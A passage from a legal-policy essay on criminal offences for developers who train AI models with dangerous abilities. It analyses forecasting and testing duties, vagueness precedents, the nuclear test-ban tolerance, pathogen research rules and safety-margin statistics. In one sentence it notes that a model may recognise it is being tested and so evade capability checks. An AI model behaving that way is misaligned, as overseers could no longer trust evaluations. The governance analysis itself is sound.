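Slabe borrowed this structure from section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Slabe describes the AI version as in substance a negligence offence, with the burden of proof reversed because the company holds the evidence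 about its own safeguards.

Reversing the burden of proof could decide a close case. A jury that thinks the precautions were 60% likely to be inadequate must acquit if the prosecution has to prove inadequacy beyond reasonable doubt, but convict if the company has to prove the precautions were adequate. American courts generally allow a legislature to make defendants prove such a defence, as long as the prosecution still has to prove every element of the crime.

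Slabe's offence would not apply to the invented company in July, because its model has not hurt anyone. A legislature could keep the offence's structure but require a listed ability instead of harm. That would change other elements as well as the first.

| | If harm triggers the offence | If an ability triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| What the prosecution proves | The company's AI system caused serious harm | The model has the listed ability |
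| Earliest possible charge | After the harm | As soon as tests reveal the ability |
| Precautions that count | Anything that makes harm less likely, including security and monitoring | Steps that could have kept the ability out, such as small trials, filtered data and a stopping rule |
| Main dispute | Whether the safeguards were good enough | Whether the company should have started or continued the run |

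Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to secure software. This was a precaution against harm and would support a defence under Slabe's version, but it would be irrelevant to an offence of failing to prevent the ability, since the model can write exploits whoever has access to it. A legislature could count containment as a precaution, but it would then be regulating how companies keep dangerous models more than whether they create them.

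It would also have to drop the deployment requirement. Otherwise, a company could train a forbidden model and leave the weights on a server without committing a crime until someone used the model, even though a thief might copy the weights in the meantime.

The main attraction of this version is that it reverses the incentive not to forecast. The February memo is damaging evidence against the company in a recklessness trial. Under this version, the memo would be part of the company's defence, together with weekly tests and a written stopping rule. Without a forecast, the second company would struggle to show due diligence.

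However, a forecast would help the company only if it was fairly low, so companies might obtain several and rely on the lowest. Suppose four teams make independent forecasts that average 38%, each with a standard error of 15 points. The lowest will typically be about 23%, which on its own implies only a 4% chance of crossing the line. To discourage this, the statute could require a company that relies on one forecast to disclose every forecast it obtained.

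A company that had taken the available precautions would still be acquitted if its model turned out to have an ability that nobody could have foreseen. Slabe accepts this as necessary for a fair offence, arguing that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. Slabe also says that a responsible developer would have little to worry about. That seems optimistic, because courts have not yet decided which precautions are reasonable before a training run and have no settled practice to consult.

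### Crimes of not looking

A legislature can punish developers for failing to forecast, which avoids the question of what they should have predicted. Banking law already works this way. Slabe points out that wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering is a federal crime in the United States, and that TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over such a failure. The prosecutor doesn't need to prove in these cases that the bank foresaw any particular transaction.

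#### Failing to forecast

Suppose a statute requires a forecast to be filed with a regulator before every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The prosecutor would have to prove that the run exceeded the threshold, that no forecast was filed in time, and that the defendant was responsible for filing it and knew the planned compute. The head of research could have known all of this on 1 March. The UK has a simpler duty of this kind for self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a regulated company commits an offence if it fails to supply information that an official notice requires.

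This offence would not cover dangerous runs below the compute threshold, honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong, or abilities that nobody thought to put on the list. A company could also file a forecast of "between 0 and 100%", so the statute would need to require each forecast to include at least the tests, the method, the expected score, the standard error and the results of the company's earlier forecasts.

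Critics could say that the law would imprison people over paperwork, even when the resulting model was harmless. Japan's experience before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster gives them some support. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that the country's nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies complied with formal procedures. A forecasting duty could likewise produce hundreds of pages that nobody uses to make a decision.

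A filed forecast establishes what the company believed on a particular date, so a company that files a 34% risk and proceeds without precautions has supplied evidence of recklessness. Filing a vague forecast doesn't protect it much, because greater uncertainty can increase the risk it has to admit. With an expected score of 38%, widening the standard error from 5 points to 30 raises the chance of crossing a 50% threshold from 0.8% to 34%.

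A company can more safely mislead a regulator by claiming too much precision, because the regulator can detect this only over many forecasts. If the company's 80% ranges are accurate, about 16 of every 20 should contain the true result. Assuming that the errors are independent, the chance that 8 or fewer would do so is about 1 in 10,000. A regulator that saw such a result could require wider ranges without having to prove that any single forecast was dishonest.

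#### Failing to test at set points

Tests during the run are easier to enforce, because they measure a model that exists. A statute could require one after each quarter of the planned compute, another after post-training, and another before anyone uses the model inside the company. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company went past one of these points without doing the required test, but wouldn't have to prove what the test would have found.

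The invented company's pre-training takes 52 days, so tests after each quarter of the run would be 13 days apart. If the ability appeared on day 14, the company might not learn of it until day 26. Weekly tests would cut the longest wait to seven days but cost more. Tests could still miss an ability if elicitation were poor or the model recognised the test. This offence also doesn't cover the decision to start training, although a company that continued after a bad result would be doing so knowingly.

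The paperwork objection is weaker here, because a real test gives the company a chance to stop. It is somewhat stronger if the company chooses and marks its own tests. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they injure someone without having employed independent investigators. But the leading independent testers were often founded by former employees of the AI companies, and they depend on those companies for access to models. Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties after an injury can outweigh the incentive not to investigate, and concludes that independent bodies need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

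#### Filing a false forecast

A forecast isn't false just because the model's result differs from it. If a company predicts a score of 38% with a standard error of 15 points and the model scores 53%, the forecast was off by one standard error, which is unremarkable. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company made a false statement about the present, for instance by giving a figure its forecasters did not believe, or by reporting only four of the six small trials it had run. The prosecutor could prove this with emails, logs and discarded results. The perjury clause in California's SB 1047 was aimed at similar false statements.

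Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles are stricter. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company that is or wants to be a regulated body commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the company knew the information was false, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Individuals can also be guilty if they destroy or suppress required information to stop the government from getting it. The maximum sentence is five years. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left this section to take effect later.

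An offence copied from section 24 would not cover an honest forecaster who used a bad method, or a company that lawfully filed nothing, so it would need a duty to forecast alongside it. The offence could also make staff reluctant to write down a number unless the law clearly protected honest error.

The paperwork objection is weakest against this offence, because a regulator that believes a false forecast may allow a run it would otherwise have stopped. Under section 25 of the British Act, the maximum sentence rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. An equivalent AI offence could reserve its longest sentences for a company that hid a worrying trial result about hacking and whose model later shut down a hospital by hacking it. The prosecutor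 would have to prove what the company had found in its trials, but not that anyone knew how the full run would turn out.

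## Crimes whose line the defendant cannot measure in advance

Suppose the legislature skips these procedural offences and simply forbids building a model that succeeds on 50% of the expert tasks. The first defendant will say it is unfair to punish her for a result she could not predict. Constitutions protect people from criminal laws they can't follow, but mostly when the law's meaning is unclear. The head of research understands the law but doesn't know, on 1 March, what her model will score.

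### Vague laws and exact ones

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the constitutional rule against vague criminal laws. Before the government can imprison someone under a law, the law must give fair notice, meaning that an ordinary person can tell what it forbids. It must also be definite enough to stop officials from enforcing it arbitrarily.

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried at most 10 years in prison. Another statute raised the minimum to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause of its definition of a violent felony covered any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and the government argued that possessing a short-barrelled shotgun was such a crime.

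The U.S. Supreme Court struck the clause down because it combined two uncertainties. Judges had to assess the risk in an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime rather than in what the defendant had done, and they had no reliable way to decide what the ordinary case was. The typical burglar might enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day. The clause also left unclear how much risk was enough. The court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases, and it treated its failures there as further evidence that the clause was hopelessly vague.

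Many criminal laws refer to a "substantial risk", and the court did not generally doubt those that apply the phrase to a defendant's real conduct. Recklessness is therefore safe from this objection, because the jury would consider the company's actual plan, data and memo. A ban on training "the kind of model that seriously threatens public safety" would be much more like the clause in *Johnson*, since a judge would have to imagine a typical model of that kind and its typical use. Parts of the Sanders and Casar bill, such as its reference to traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, are open to a related objection.

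The invented statute is much more exact, provided it also specifies the tools and the number of attempts. The same model can score far higher with better tools or more attempts.

Prosecutors would also rely on *Nash v. United States* (1913). Officers of a turpentine company had been convicted of conspiring to restrain trade. Earlier rulings had limited the offence to *undue* restraints, so the officers argued that an honest businessman could go to prison because a jury later disagreed with him about a matter of degree. Justice Holmes replied that in many other cases too "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly". The U.S. Supreme Court still reversed the convictions, because the judge's instructions would have let the jury convict on evidence of cheating alone.

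This is an answer to a developer who complains that nobody can say exactly what a "gross deviation" is, but a weaker answer to one who couldn't predict her model's score. The turpentine dealers knew what they were doing and had to estimate how a jury would judge it. The head of research knows how the court will judge a score of 53%, but she doesn't know whether her model will get that score.

Holmes also gave the example of someone who drives furiously into a crowd, and who might be guilty of murder even if he did not expect to kill anyone. The driver is closer to her position because he misjudges a consequence. But Holmes tied the rule to the danger that common experience would reveal in the circumstances the person knew about. People know from common experience that driving into a crowd can kill, but they have no such experience of an ability that no model has yet had.

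### Foreseeability under the European Convention

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has also read it as requiring clear definitions of crimes. According to the court's *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), which its staff prepared and which does not bind it, people must be able to work out which acts will make them liable, though they may need to read earlier judgments or consult a lawyer.

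*Cantoni v. France* (1996) shows how much uncertainty a criminal law may contain. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide and similar goods. French law reserved "medicinal products" for pharmacists, and lower courts had disagreed about whether such goods qualified. A court fined him 10,000 francs. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases first, voted 15 to 9 that the definition was too imprecise.

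The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It held that a definition can have grey areas if it is clear in the large majority of cases, and that professionals can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. France's highest court had also ruled consistently on such products since at least 1957, so a lawyer could have warned Cantoni that he might be prosecuted.

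A court would expect the same care from an AI developer. But the first developer charged under a new statute would have no earlier judgments to consult. Her lawyer could explain the 50% line but could not predict the model's score.

Another part of the European Court of Human Rights guide might help her more. Article 7 requires a mental link between the offender and the conduct before a state imposes a penalty, although it permits some presumptions of liability. A European state that imprisoned developers without any proof of fault could therefore face a challenge even if its statute was clear.

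### Drivers who could not feel the limit

On 27 March 1982, police in California arrested Richard Burg for drunk driving. A test 50 minutes later put his blood alcohol at 0.23%. The state had recently made it an offence to drive with 0.10% or more, whether or not the alcohol had impaired the driver. Burg argued that the law gave no notice of what it prohibited, because nobody can feel the difference between 0.09% and 0.10%.

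In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the Supreme Court of California called this a claim that the law was "void for preciseness". It accepted that drivers probably can't sense their exact blood-alcohol level, but unanimously upheld the law. An exact figure leaves the police no discretion, and the court saw no sense in holding that the same precision made the law unfair to drivers.

The constitution's fair notice requirement can be met even if a person can't check which side of the legal line they are on when they act. Anyone who has drunk enough to approach the limit knows that they have been drinking. A driver above 0.05% also already risked conviction for a separate offence, driving under the influence. Charts for estimating blood alcohol were easy to find, and the state's free handbook warned that a 160-pound person could reach the limit with three or four drinks in an hour. Drivers who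 used a chart might still misjudge, but the court, quoting *Nash*, held that they bore that risk.

This precedent is the most useful one for a prosecutor. The Supreme Court of California upheld a criminal threshold that defendants couldn't measure for themselves, and did not require proof that they knew their level. If other courts took the same approach, a developer would probably fail to get the invented statute struck down merely because she couldn't foresee the score. A knowledge requirement like the one the U.S. Supreme Court read into the machine-gun law in *Staples* would protect her better.

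An earlier Californian ruling, *Alfaro*, had reached the opposite conclusion. Ezel's *TX JM-68* summarises a 1983 opinion in which the Texas attorney general rejected *Alfaro*, and it quotes the ruling's objection that drivers had no "reasonable means of ascertaining and avoiding" the offence. The charts were a good answer to that objection in 1983, but developers have nothing comparable. Zhang and colleagues' capability boundary comes closest, since it estimates the best score that models have reached with a given amount of compute, but none of its six tests measures hacking.

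Drivers can also be certain of staying legal by not drinking or by taking a taxi. The head of research can be certain only by cancelling the training run or making it so small that the model is far weaker, and in most cases that would mean giving up a lawful and useful model. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.09% is already dangerous, which is partly why the court had little sympathy for someone who takes a last sip. People can disagree about whether a model that succeeds on 45% of break-in tasks is dangerous in the same way, but the legislature has chosen to allow such a model.

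The largest difference is that Burg already had a blood alcohol level when he started the car, whereas the model has no score when the head of research starts the run. The comparison works much better in July, when the model is finished. A company that uses it then without testing it resembles a driver who has had several drinks and doesn't look at the chart.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibits any underground weapon test "having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons" (*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, White House, 1976). Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the two delegations left the figure blank in their draft so that President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev could settle it at their summit.

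Weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly. The treaty itself made no allowance for this, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a separate understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the understanding in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Each breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about it. The United States added that it would review every breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. The Soviet side had raised the idea in spring 1974, and the two governments discussed it that autumn and again in 1976. The understanding went to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976.

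The understanding does not specify how many kilotons over the limit is "slight", so the tolerance brought back some of the vagueness that an exact figure had avoided. Arguments about compliance also continued. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Soviet Union of violations, though other analysts later judged Soviet tests consistent with the limit. Each government had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, whose strength depends partly on the local rock.

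The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better verification. According to FAS, the new rules let inspectors visit any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and measure the explosion directly if the planned yield was above 50. Inspection rights therefore depended on a forecast and began at about a quarter of the treaty's limit. An AI statute could similarly require outside testers to monitor any training run with a forecast score above, say, 15%.

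The tolerance itself is harder to apply to AI. A government that went slightly over the limit had to answer questions from the other government, but nobody risked prison. Weapon designers had also tested many similar devices and could aim for a yield comfortably below the limit, whereas a developer can't set her model's hacking score in the same way. An accidental 155-kiloton explosion is soon over, while a model that scores 53% remains on the company's computers, where someone could copy it. A tolerance for AI would therefore have to include rules for what the company must do with the model afterwards.

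### Results that researchers "reasonably anticipate"

Biologists who alter viruses face a problem much like the head of research's, because a dangerous virus may not exist until their experiment creates it. American policy has therefore relied on what experts would expect before the experiment.

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued rules for federally funded research on dangerous pathogens, to take effect a year later. Whether the rules covered a project depended partly on whether certain results were "reasonably anticipated". A result met that test if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not have to be confident of it, but a result that was technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. Before the work began, the lead researcher made the first assessment of the likely results, and a review body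 at the institution checked it. The riskiest proposals also needed review by the federal department that would fund them.

Officials have dealt with an uncertain forecast before. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) questioned whether a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, to combine parts of bat coronaviruses fell under a funding pause for experiments reasonably anticipated to make such viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth argued that it did not. The NIH agreed, on the condition that the researchers stop and report it if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

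In a later experiment, mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report. The disagreement had shifted from what anyone could have anticipated to whether a measured result had triggered the condition, a question that is easier to settle but can still be disputed.

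On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing the science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was complete. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. While the suspension lasts, the order's definition of that research determines which federally funded work has to stop.

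That definition covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that *seeks or achieves* one of several listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. It therefore depends much more on what the researchers wanted and what they got than on what the expert expected. A laboratory that gets a listed outcome by surprise has still achieved it. That is harsh, but the penalty is the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years, whereas a criminal statute with the same wording would imprison people for results they did not expect.

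The comparison with AI also has limits. A biologist usually starts from a known virus and makes a specific change, so outside experts can often judge the likely effect from the proposal. To judge a training run, outside experts would need the company's small test models and data. The government can also enforce the pathogen rules by withholding research funding, which would have little effect on a company that pays for its own chips.

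### Trying the three devices on AI forecasts

With a safety margin, the legal duty begins below the forbidden level. The margin has to be larger when the forecast is less accurate. Nuclear engineers already use this principle. In work on maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions, the National Academies call for performance margins that are high enough relative to the uncertainties.

Suppose the statute allows a run only if the forecast leaves at most a 5% chance of crossing the 50% line. If errors are normally distributed with standard error s, the highest forecast that qualifies is

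50 − 1.64 × s.

For a 1% chance, the multiplier is 2.33.

| Forecasting method | Standard error | Highest forecast at 5% risk | Highest forecast at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts on familiar tests | 5 points | 42% | 38% |
| Hinted method on hard tests | 6 points | 40% | 36% |
| The February memo | 15 points | 25% | 15% |
| Ordinary fits on hard tests | 31 points | None | None |

The invented company's forecast of 38% would fail the 5% test if its standard error were 15 points and pass if it were 6. A developer using ordinary methods on hard tests could not start any run, because even a forecast of zero would leave slightly more than a 5% chance of crossing the line. The normal curve exaggerates the problem a little in that case, since scores can't be negative, but a margin set this way would still stop many runs that would have been lawful.

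It would also give companies equally strong reasons to forecast better and to understate their errors. By comparison, a developer whose compute estimate could be 30% too low can stay under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by planning for no more than 7 × 10²⁴.

A tolerance works in the other direction, by excusing results slightly over the line. Suppose the statute excuses scores of up to 55%. With a forecast of 38% and a standard error of 5 points, the chance of committing the offence falls from 0.8% to about 0.03%. With a standard error of 15 points, it falls only from 21% to 13%, and with 31 points, from 35% to 29%. The tolerance therefore reduces the risk by the smallest proportion when forecasts are least accurate. Widening it enough to cover those errors would excuse almost any model.

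A small tolerance works much better for errors in the test itself. A model whose true success rate is 45% has about a 32% chance of succeeding on at least half of 40 tasks if it tries each once, but only about an 8% chance of scoring above 55%. The tolerance would therefore protect many developers whose models were actually below the line.

Companies that know about a 5-point tolerance may treat 55% as the limit. The test-ban understanding guarded against this by excusing only unintended breaches, and only one or two a year. That allowance would be too generous for a company that finishes two large runs a year, since it could cross the line every time. A better version would excuse one small breach if the company's forecast had met the required margin and the company promptly deleted the model or removed the ability.

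Reasonable anticipation does not require an exact margin, which suits a field where even the standard errors are uncertain. Under the 2024 definition, the February memo's 21% would surely count as a non-trivial likelihood. The 0.8% from a more accurate forecast probably would not, though experts might disagree if the ability were dangerous enough.

Expert forecasts have been both too low and too high, which is a reason to be careful about which experts set the legal standard. A standard based on the expectations of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would have missed the first model to match top virologists. A standard based on the forecasts for the laboratory experiment would have covered models that gave novices no measurable help. A company's own forecasters have better information than either panel, but they also have a stake in what the forecast is.

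Those errors are easier to accept if anticipating an ability leads to an outside review rather than a prosecution. The statute could then add a condition like the one the NIH set for EcoHealth, such as requiring the company to stop and report if any version of the model succeeded on 30% of the tasks during training. This would catch some abilities the experts had failed to anticipate, but it would miss a model that went from 10% to 55% between two weekly tests.
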